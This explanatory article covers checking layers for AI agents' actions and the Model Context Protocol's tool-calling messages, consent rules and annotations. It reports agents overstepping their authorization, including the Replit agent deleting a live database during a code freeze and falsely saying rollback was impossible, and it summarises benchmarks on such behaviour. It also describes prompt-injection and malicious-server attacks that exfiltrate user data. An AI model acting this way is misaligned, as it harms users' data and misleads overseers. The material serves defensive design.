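# Independent checks on AI agents' actions, and tool access through the Model Context Protocol

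## How an agent acts, and where a separate check can stand

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use software tools as well as write text. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and an office agent searches a mailbox and sends messages. The model writes each action as text, and the program then carries it out. Developers can add a checking layer outside the agent that reviews a proposed action before the program carries it out, and allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. The checking layer is a grader if a model called separately from the agent makes the decision, and a policy engine if it enforces written rules that always give the same answer for the same input.

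### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate tool calls or replies. One pass goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
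2. The model reads the context and produces either a reply to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
3. The harness runs the function, with whatever files, network access and credentials it holds. Some tools belong to the harness itself, and others sit on servers that it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for offering tools to agents.
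4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the loop returns to the first step.

According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the prompt grows as the conversation does. A user who types one sentence may therefore start several hundred actions that they never mentioned.

When step 2 ends, nothing outside the model has changed. The tool call is still only text, and the harness can drop it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes a check at this point. When the agent proposes a call t with the environment in state s, the monitor suspends execution, computes the state the call would produce, s′ = Δ(s, t), and applies its policy Π to that state. If Π(s′) = Block, the monitor discards s′ and sends the agent structured feedback so that it can try another way. Otherwise the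 tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Much of the practical difficulty is in computing Δ, because it is often hard to tell what a shell command will do before it runs.

An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for such a check, since it can only influence what the model proposes. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but nothing beyond those instructions enforced it, and the agent had credentials that worked on the production system.

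The slides also recommend that an approval cover one exact effect (these recipients, this version of the file) and lapse after a set time. Just before acting, the program should confirm that nothing the approval depended on has changed. If a score changes after a teacher approves the release of grades, the approval does not cover the new list.

### Before the action, on its result, or on the finished work

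Only a check before the action can prevent it. But the checker, whether a person or a program, must judge every proposed step without having seen its consequences. People find this so tiresome that many approve prompts without reading them.

A check on the result comes after the tool has run and before its output enters the model's context. It cannot reverse the call, but it can protect the next pass of the loop from text in a web page or file that may steer the model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has checks both before and after a tool runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a classifier judges actions before they execute, and a separate probe scans tool outputs and adds a warning to the context when an output looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

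A check on finished work happens only once the agent has something to hand over, such as a patch or a report, which a reviewer then accepts or sends back. This suits work that stays reversible until someone accepts it, but is little help once the agent has sent an email. The reviewer also needs evidence other than the agent's own account. In the Replit case, the agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but a restore then worked.

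A monitor that can only release or refuse an effect has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can instead hold the effect in a staging area and validate it later, at the point of commitment. The monitor must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the effect had taken place.

### The reference monitor

The idea of an unavoidable check is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write programs to attack it from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with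 a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson attached three requirements:

- **Always invoked.** If some group of programs can skip the mechanism, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** A mechanism that a user can alter protects nothing.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

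He applied them to a real system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that confinement while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always in force. GCOS III could not count as the monitor itself, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. The panel also did not accept attack exercises as a replacement for verification. Anderson wrote that if a team tried to break in and failed, one could conclude only that the security of the system was unknown.

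Access control also separates specifying what is allowed from enforcing it. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, assigns the first job to a protection system and the second to a reference monitor. Modern systems often use two running components. A policy decision point receives a request and returns a verdict, and a policy enforcement point in the path of the request acts on that verdict. In an agent system, the grader or policy engine makes the decision, and the harness or a gateway (a relay that tool calls pass through on their way to servers) enforces it. Both components have to work, because the check fails if some route to the tools bypasses it or if the decision component approves the wrong actions.

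### How far a grader meets the requirements

The enforcement point determines whether a grader is always invoked, so a grader can meet this requirement as well as a rule can, though doing so takes some engineering. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found access checks inside individual tools, so a limit on the file tool did not apply to the shell. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the check, which requires isolation. On a single machine, a sandbox can provide this isolation by limiting the files, programs and networks the agent can reach. For cloud services, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes that every path by which an agent could change a resource should accept only the checking component's credentials.

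Developers can only partly protect a grader from tampering by the agent. They can keep the grader's weights, instructions and settings out of the agent's reach, but they cannot stop the agent from influencing the grader's input, because the agent writes the action being judged. Li and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a model-based permission monitor receives text the agent controls. Anthropic reduces this influence by removing the agent's prose and all tool outputs from what its classifier reads. The classifier still reads the tool calls, which the agent writes, along with the user's messages.

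A language model cannot meet the third requirement. If a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to verify, so are billions of numerical weights, and no known analysis establishes the model's verdict for every input. Developers can run it on many cases and count the errors, but Anderson's panel found that kind of evidence insufficient. A policy engine with a short list of rules can come much closer to meeting the requirement.

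A grader is still useful because, as *Kairos* puts it, authorization often depends on intent that a monitor "cannot specify in advance". For example, a rule can forbid the deletion of backup files, but it can't determine whether a user who asked for a tidy-up meant to include the backups. A grader can assess that intent, which is what people care about, but its answer can't be verified the way a policy engine's answer to a narrower question can. Both improve on rules written into the agent's own prompt, which according to Li and colleagues satisfy none of Anderson's requirements.

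### What a check has to catch, and how to count its errors

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by cause. In an overeager action, the agent understands the user's goal and pursues it, but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Such actions are hard for a checker to judge because they look like sensible problem-solving. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a cause.

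Two numbers describe how often a checking layer errs. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. A checker that lets 3 of the 20 through has a miss rate of 15%. If it also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is 5%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this checker gets 948 of the 1,000 decisions right, while one that approved everything would get 980 right without stopping any dangerous actions.

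### OverEager-Bench: overstepping on harmless tasks

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 scenarios for measuring how often a checking layer would have something to catch when no attacker is involved. In the opening example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two project files, two pieces of rubbish and an old file with the only copy of some production credentials. The task requires deleting only the rubbish, but three of the four agents tested also deleted the credentials.

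They count an operation as overeager if it lies outside the set A of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location fixed in advance:

Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (writes(op) ≠ ∅ ∨ reads(op) ∩ R_sensitive ≠ ∅)

Fixed rules apply this test to a log of each run, including file edits made outside the shell. Every scenario also had to distinguish caution from carelessness, meaning that a scripted cautious agent had to set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one.

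A paired test in Claude Code used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a block of text stating the limits of the user's consent. With GLM-4.6, the rate of overeager runs was 0.0% with the block and 17.1% without it. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 when the block was removed, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The effect is smaller in the full benchmark, where the wording, files and distractions also vary. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits and 11.8% of those that stated them explicitly. For MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Results from the 76-scenario set are also unstable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

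The choice of harness made a larger difference. These are the rates on the 500 scenarios for the three models that the authors ran in all four products:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, completed 74.8% of tasks against 69.9% for Claude Code, so its low rates did not come from doing less. Qu and colleagues attribute them to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. But they had switched off interactive confirmation for the tests, so some other feature of the harness may be responsible.

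With confirmation off, the table shows what a checking layer would face, not what users would see under a product's default settings. The rates are probably somewhat high, because human annotators who reviewed 50 runs agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, though they found none that the rules had missed. The 27.7% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code also seems inconsistent with the paper's other figures. The paper lists 14 critical violations for that pairing, yet reports that 8.8% of runs contained at least one, which would mean 44 of 500 runs.

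Later benchmarks found overstepping at similar or higher rates. In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that combined four agents with five models, 19.51% of harmless tasks led to overeager behaviour. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, planted a tempting shortcut in every task, and the most capable of their 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. They present this as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

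Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, started from 44 documented incidents and ran newer models through 286 tasks. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort setting and harness. More reasoning effort left the overall rate almost unchanged. Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped less often (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6%), though this is a correlation. Ordinary task pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% compared with 17.6%), so a checker built only to spot attackers would target the less frequent trigger.

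## The Model Context Protocol: how tools are listed and called

A checking layer can judge a tool call only if it can read which tool the agent is trying to run and with what arguments. Many tools belong to outside companies, and each company could use its own format for describing its tools and accepting calls. MCP gives them a common format, so an application can use a tool even if its developers have never worked with the tool's developers.

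### The saving from a standard

Suppose M applications each need to use N tools. Without a standard, someone has to write a connector for every pair, which makes M × N connectors. With a standard, each application's developer and each tool's owner implement the protocol once, which makes M + N implementations. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that is 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. Adding an eleventh application would take one more implementation instead of 50 more connectors.

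The saving only appears at scale, since two applications and two tools need four pieces of work with or without the protocol. It also requires both sides to support compatible versions of the protocol. Checks benefit too, because a gateway only has to parse one message format to apply its rules to calls to all 50 tools.

### Origin, governance and adoption

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024. In December 2025 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer and one of the protocol's core maintainers, gives both dates in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). Contributors submit changes as written proposals called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The core maintainers decide on changes, and the lead maintainers can veto their decisions.

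Anthropic's rivals use the protocol too. OpenAI's Codex CLI can call tools on MCP servers, and the announcement of the latest version includes supportive statements from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Microsoft credits MCP with taking its Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands.

According to the same announcement, developers download the main software development kits (SDKs, libraries for building clients and servers) close to half a billion times a month, and the Python and TypeScript kits have each passed a billion total downloads. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, puts monthly downloads at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. It also reports more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory. Download counts are a better measure of growth than of use,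 because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly. One of the few figures on use comes from Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, which reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' monthly interactive queries.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the harness. A server is a program that offers tools or data. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and then a second when it connects to a server for local files.

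A server can run on the user's own machine, where the host typically starts it and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (stdio). A remote server receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically handles many clients at once.

Servers can offer three kinds of thing:

- **Tools** are functions that the model can choose to run.
- **Resources** are data that the application can read, such as a file or a database record.
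- **Prompts** are reusable templates for working with the model.

A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with worked examples of good queries. What follows is mostly about tools, because they are what let an agent change things.

The Model Context Protocol's design principles keep the full conversation with the host. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to access other servers' data. Where a check runs therefore limits the information it can use. A check inside the host can compare a call with what the user asked for, but a server receives only the calls sent to it. A gateway receives calls to many servers, but not the conversation unless the host forwards it. None of these checks can use MCP to monitor the harness's built-in tools, such as a shell, because calls to those tools never become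 MCP messages.

### One exchange, message by message

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for writing requests as named fields and matching each reply to its request by an `id`. The messages below are adapted from a weather example in MCP's *Tools* specification. For brevity, the requests omit `_meta`, a block of details about the client that every real request must include.

The client first asks the server what tools it has:

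```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {}
}
```

The server replies with a definition of each tool:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "get_weather",
        "description": "Returns today's weather for one place",
        "title": "Weather lookup",
        "inputSchema": {
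          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "place": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "A city name or a zip code"
            }
          },
          "required": ["place"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The input schema describes the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. Here the tool needs one text argument, `place`. A definition can also include annotations, which are the server's own claims about how the tool behaves. A client must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

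**What the model sees.** The harness normally puts each tool's name, description and input schema into the model's context, where the definitions from all connected servers take up space. The model has no other information about the tools, so a misleading description can lead it to a bad choice.

**Fields not passed to the model.** The harness does not pass the `id` or the caching fields to the model. The `ttlMs` value lets the harness reuse this list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) before requesting it again. The `title` is for display to people. The application's developers make the final choice of which fields the model receives, because MCP governs messages between client and server, not what an application sends to its model.

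A server's tool list can depend on the caller's permissions, so a server can hide its deletion tools from the model when the user has read-only access. The server must still check permissions on every call, because a client could send the name of a tool that was never on its list.

Suppose the user now asks about the weather in New York. The model produces a tool call with a name and arguments. The harness works out which server the tool belongs to, and that server's client sends:

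```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "place": "New York" }
  }
}
```

The model wrote only the tool's name and the arguments. The harness supplied everything else, including any credentials that the server requires, which the model does not need to see. A check in the host has to act before the host sends this message, because afterwards only a gateway or the server itself can stop the action.

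The server runs the function and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "New York: 72°F and partly cloudy"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

In the *Architecture overview*'s sample code, the application adds only the `content` to the conversation, so the model reads the weather report and not the fields around it. The specification requires servers to sanitize their output, but a client can't be sure a server has done so. A check on tool results therefore has to assume that an outsider may have written this text.

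### An error the model can correct

Now suppose the model had sent "East Coast" as the place. The request has the right form, because the schema asks only for text, but the tool can't use it. The server might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "No match for 'East Coast'. Give a city name or zip code."
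      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

This is a tool execution error. It arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, and clients should pass it to the model. The model can then use the explanation to call the tool again with "New York", without the user stepping in.

If the client instead asks for a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which has an `error` field and no result:

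```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "error": {
    "code": -32602,
    "message": "Unknown tool: invalid_tool_name"
  }
}
```

Clients don't have to show protocol errors to the model, because a model is less likely to be able to fix them. Earlier guidance was unclear about which kind of error a bad argument should produce. SEP-1303, the Model Context Protocol proposal that settled the question, argued that tasks were failing because the model never received the explanation it could have used to correct itself.

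### The same call before and after 28 July 2026

The core of a tool call has barely changed since the Model Context Protocol launched. The weather request has the same method, name and arguments in the November 2024 specification as in the current one. Over HTTP, however, the messages around the call changed considerably in the protocol's fifth version, named 2026-07-28 after its release date.

Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, a client had to introduce itself before it could call anything. (These examples omit the headers that describe the content format.)

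```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"initialize",
 "params":{"clientInfo":{"name":"city-guide","version":"2.3"},
           "capabilities":{},"protocolVersion":"2025-11-25"}}
```

The server answered, often with a session identifier, and the client confirmed that it was ready. The client then repeated the identifier with every call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
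Mcp-Session-Id: 52e7b1d4-90af

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":2,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"get_weather",
           "arguments":{"place":"New York"}}}
```

Under the new version, the client can send the call straight away:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_weather
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":1,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"get_weather",
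   "arguments":{"place":"New York"},
   "_meta":{
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name":"city-guide","version":"2.3"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{}}}}
```

The protocol no longer uses an opening handshake. Instead, each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta`. A client can learn a server's capabilities in advance by sending an optional `server/discover` request, which every server must support. The example in the release announcement omits the version and capabilities from `_meta`, so a request copied from it unchanged would not meet the specification, which requires both.

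The session identifier caused trouble when a company ran several copies of a server to share the load. A client's later requests had to go to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. Not every server had this problem, because the old version required the handshake but left session identifiers to the implementer (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). Now any copy can take any request, and a simple load balancer can send requests to each copy in turn.

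With this change, clients can no longer resume a stream of results after a connection breaks. They lose the request in progress and have to send it again with a new `id`. Repeating a weather lookup is harmless, but a tool that sends emails or makes payments may already have acted when the connection failed. Its developer therefore needs another way to stop a repeated request from taking effect twice.

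### State in explicit handles

Some tools still need to keep information between calls. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed that the server give the model an identifier, called a handle, to pass back in later calls. For example, a shopping server's `create_basket` tool might return `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model then calls `add_item` with that value as the `basket_id`, along with the product, and the server looks up the basket. The protocol treats the handle as ordinary text in the result and as an ordinary argument in the next call.

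The maintainers report, without giving measurements, that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them and use them across tools. Handles also help a checker, because the call itself now identifies what it will affect. For example, a grader that reads only tool calls can tell that an agent created one basket and is about to empty another. With session state, the call might not show which basket the agent is about to empty.

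The model can also copy a handle wrongly, or use one it found in somebody else's document. The specification therefore advises servers that authenticate users to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. A server without authentication has to rely on the handle being secret, so it should generate handles that are hard to guess and that expire.

### Headers that a gateway can read

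In the old request, the tool name appeared only in the body, so a gateway had to parse the whole JSON message before it could treat `get_weather` differently from `delete_project`. The new `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat the method and tool name at the top of the request. Policy engines can now read them without inspecting the body, according to an Agentic AI Foundation article on the change.

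Because the tool's name is copied, a mistake or an attack could make a request's header and body differ. If the header named a harmless tool and the body a dangerous one, a gateway could approve the harmless tool while the server ran the dangerous one. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specification requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ, the server must reject the request with error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`.

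A rule based on the tool's name can still be too coarse. For example, `execute_sql` might read one row or erase a table, depending on its arguments. A server can also mark simple arguments to be copied into headers. In the specification's example, a database server does this for the region where the query should run. The query stays in the body, so a gateway still has to read the body to check the query.

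Tool names are unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so a gateway's rule has to specify the server's address as well as the tool's name. Calls to a local server through standard input and output have no HTTP headers and do not pass through a network gateway.

### Questions in the middle of a call

A server sometimes needs something from the user partway through a call, such as confirmation that it should delete three files. MCP's term for this is elicitation. Under the old version, the server sent its own request to the client over a stream that both kept open. Under the new one, the server replies with `"resultType": "input_required"` and a list of questions, and it can add text called `requestState` that records its progress. The host collects the answers, and the client repeats the original call with a new `id`, the answers and the unchanged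 `requestState`, so any copy of the server can finish the job.

Supabase, a database company, says it will use this to ask users before it runs a query that would delete data. The server can ask only while it is processing a client's request, so every question relates to something the user or the agent started. These questions let the company that knows the tool best add a check. But the server can't determine whether the user's task called for the deletion, because it doesn't see the conversation.

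An optional extension called Tasks now handles work that takes longer than a normal request. The server returns a handle for the job, and the client checks the job's status until it finishes. Another extension, MCP Apps, lets a server show an interactive page inside the conversation. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, actions a user starts from such a page go through the same audit and consent path as direct tool calls.

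### Deprecated features and the twelve-month rule

The release also marks several features as deprecated, meaning that they still work but new software should not adopt them. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) registry gives the replacements and the earliest date on which the maintainers could remove each feature:

| Feature | What it does | Replacement | Earliest removal |
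|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Tells a server which folders to work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings | First version released on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets a server request text from the host's model | Direct calls to a model provider | First version released on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the client | Standard error output or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard | First version released on or after 28 July 2027 |
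| Dynamic Client Registration | Lets an application register itself with a login service | Client ID Metadata Documents | First version released on or after 28 July 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE transport | Connects to remote servers in the original way | Streamable HTTP, the current method | Three months after the deprecation policy became final |

Sampling matters most for oversight. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that sampling made servers depend on the client's model, which blurred trust boundaries and made servers harder to secure. A server that follows the new advice calls its own model instead.

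The twelve-month rule comes from SEP-2596, the Model Context Protocol's lifecycle policy. A feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months after the release of the first version that marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can then remove it from the next version they publish, but they don't have to. A version published in June 2027, for instance, would still have to include Roots, and the version after that would be the earliest that could remove it.

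The policy responds to cases such as batching, a feature for sending several requests together, which was added in March 2025 and removed three months later without warning. Although McCaffrey describes the twelve months as a guarantee, the maintainers can shorten the period to as little as ninety days if attackers are exploiting a feature or someone has published a security advisory about it, and the problem cannot be fixed while the feature remains.

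The official sources give different periods before the HTTP+SSE transport is removed. The announcement gives a year, whereas the registry and the policy give three months, on the grounds that developers had known about the change since March 2025. It is safer for anyone who still depends on the transport to plan for three months. Sessions and the handshake had no deprecation period because they were removed in the same version that introduced the deprecation rule. The maintainers call this a clean break that they do not intend to repeat.

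### Moving to the new version

Server developers have to find every place where their server relies on the handshake or a session, and replace any remembered state with handles. The server must also read the client's details from each request, compare headers with bodies and answer `server/discover`. Client developers have to add `_meta` and the new headers to every request and handle the `input_required` reply. The official SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# already support the new version, so much of this work consists of upgrading a library, but developers still have to decide where a server should keep its state.

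Software written for the release candidate of May 2026 may need corrections too. For example, the post that introduced the candidate spelled the reply type `inputRequired`, but the final text uses `input_required`. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page also lists new numbers for several error codes from earlier drafts, including `HeaderMismatch`.

Old and new software can work together if one side supports both versions. A client that supports both can try a request in the new form first. If the server answers with one of the new version's error messages, the client corrects the request or switches to a version the server lists as supported. If the request fails with an empty or unfamiliar reply, the client falls back to the old handshake.

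Gateways need more care during this period because servers on older versions do not compare the headers with the body. The specification advises a gateway that enforces policy on copied headers to check the protocol version first and reject requests that use an older version or give none. Until all its clients and servers have upgraded, an organization must therefore either block some of them or have its gateway keep reading the bodies.

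## What MCP says about risk, consent and authorization

A program can send a valid MCP message without anyone having agreed to the action, so the specification also has rules on consent and risk. Rules marked MUST are binding. Those marked SHOULD are recommendations that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and those marked MAY are optional.

### Binding rules and recommendations

The Model Context Protocol's page on tools gives these rules for the safety of tool calls:

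| | MUST | SHOULD |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitize outputs | |
| Clients and applications | Treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Let a person deny tool calls, request confirmation for sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them, validate results before the model reads them, set time limits, keep logs |

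MCP recommends, but does not require, the user's main safeguard, a person who can deny a tool call. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a security analysis of MCP, links the small number of absolute requirements to the aim of staying compatible with very different agents. For example, an agent that processes invoices overnight has nobody available to click "allow", so a binding rule would exclude it from the standard.

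This flexibility lets a developer replace the person with a grader or a policy engine, but it also lets the developer omit the check entirely. A client that approves everything sends the same `tools/call` message as one that asks a person first, so the server can't tell them apart. The server also can't tell whether a client follows the binding rule on annotations, because no message shows how the client treated them.

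*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." MCP allows for checks in the host, at a gateway and in the server, but the developers of those components have to add them.

The NSA also warns that an approval can go out of date. A server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without a new request for consent. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp. The server offered a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that led the agent to expose the user's messages. A host could catch this by storing the description the user approved and comparing it with the current one. This check would still miss a change in the server's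 code if the description stayed the same.

### The four hints

A server can describe a tool's behaviour with four optional annotations, which the Model Context Protocol introduced in March 2025. Each is true or false:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
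| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to call repeatedly and reaches the outside world. Many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

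The first three hints mostly help a client decide what to do before a call. For instance, if a user asks an agent to clear out old files and it chooses `delete_file`, the client can respond to `destructiveHint` by listing the files and asking for confirmation. `idempotentHint` has become more useful since the July 2026 revision, because clients must now resend any request they lose when a connection breaks. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, when the output may contain an attacker's text. The hint's meaning depends on the deployment, since "outside" could mean beyond the machine or beyond the company network.

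A hint applies to the whole tool, so it has to cover the worst case. A tool that can both read and delete files must be marked as destructive, even when the agent uses it only to read. A client that follows the hint will then interrupt the user for harmless calls.

### Can an untrusted hint be useful?

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised the main objection when contributors reviewed the original proposal. He agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag known to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The specification is a compromise. It calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give hints from familiar servers.

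The cautious defaults make the objection stronger. A client that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and open to the outside world, so a server adds nothing by confirming this. A hint gives such a client new information only when it justifies less caution, for example by declaring a tool read-only, and an attacker would want to fake that kind of hint.

In a Model Context Protocol post of March 2026, the maintainers accepted that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. They argue that annotations are still useful when a client has other reasons to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can let their annotations determine which calls need confirmation, while annotations from an unknown server are informational at best. A policy engine can also use annotations as one of several inputs to rules such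 as "no destructive tools without approval".

The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. They distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. They say that a proposed annotation belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime if it is valuable only when it is true.

This answers the objection for companies that run their own servers, but less so for individual users. The maintainers acknowledge that most clients trust any server the user has installed. A client may therefore skip confirmations based on hints from a server unfamiliar to the user. Annotations have other possible uses, but no client lets users filter tools by them or shows them in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable.

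### The lethal trifecta

Accurate hints would still not be enough, because a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally.

Prompt injection is a danger because a language model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. If an agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out, one malicious email or web page can direct it to leak that private data. Removing any one of these three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, though an injected instruction could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

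Suppose a user installs a server with a tool called `search_emails`. The tool gives the agent private data and also untrusted content, because anyone can send the user an email, but it can't send data out. The user then adds a second server that fetches web pages. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can also send data out, so the session now has all three capabilities. Neither server changed when the user combined them, so a review of either one alone would have missed the risk.

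Software companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out. They can't do this for combinations of tools that users put together, which is why Willison singles out MCP. A single server can also have the flaw. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed the private contents.

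Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. He advises users to avoid the combination. Following that advice would make an office assistant much less useful, since it often needs to read mail, search the web and send messages.

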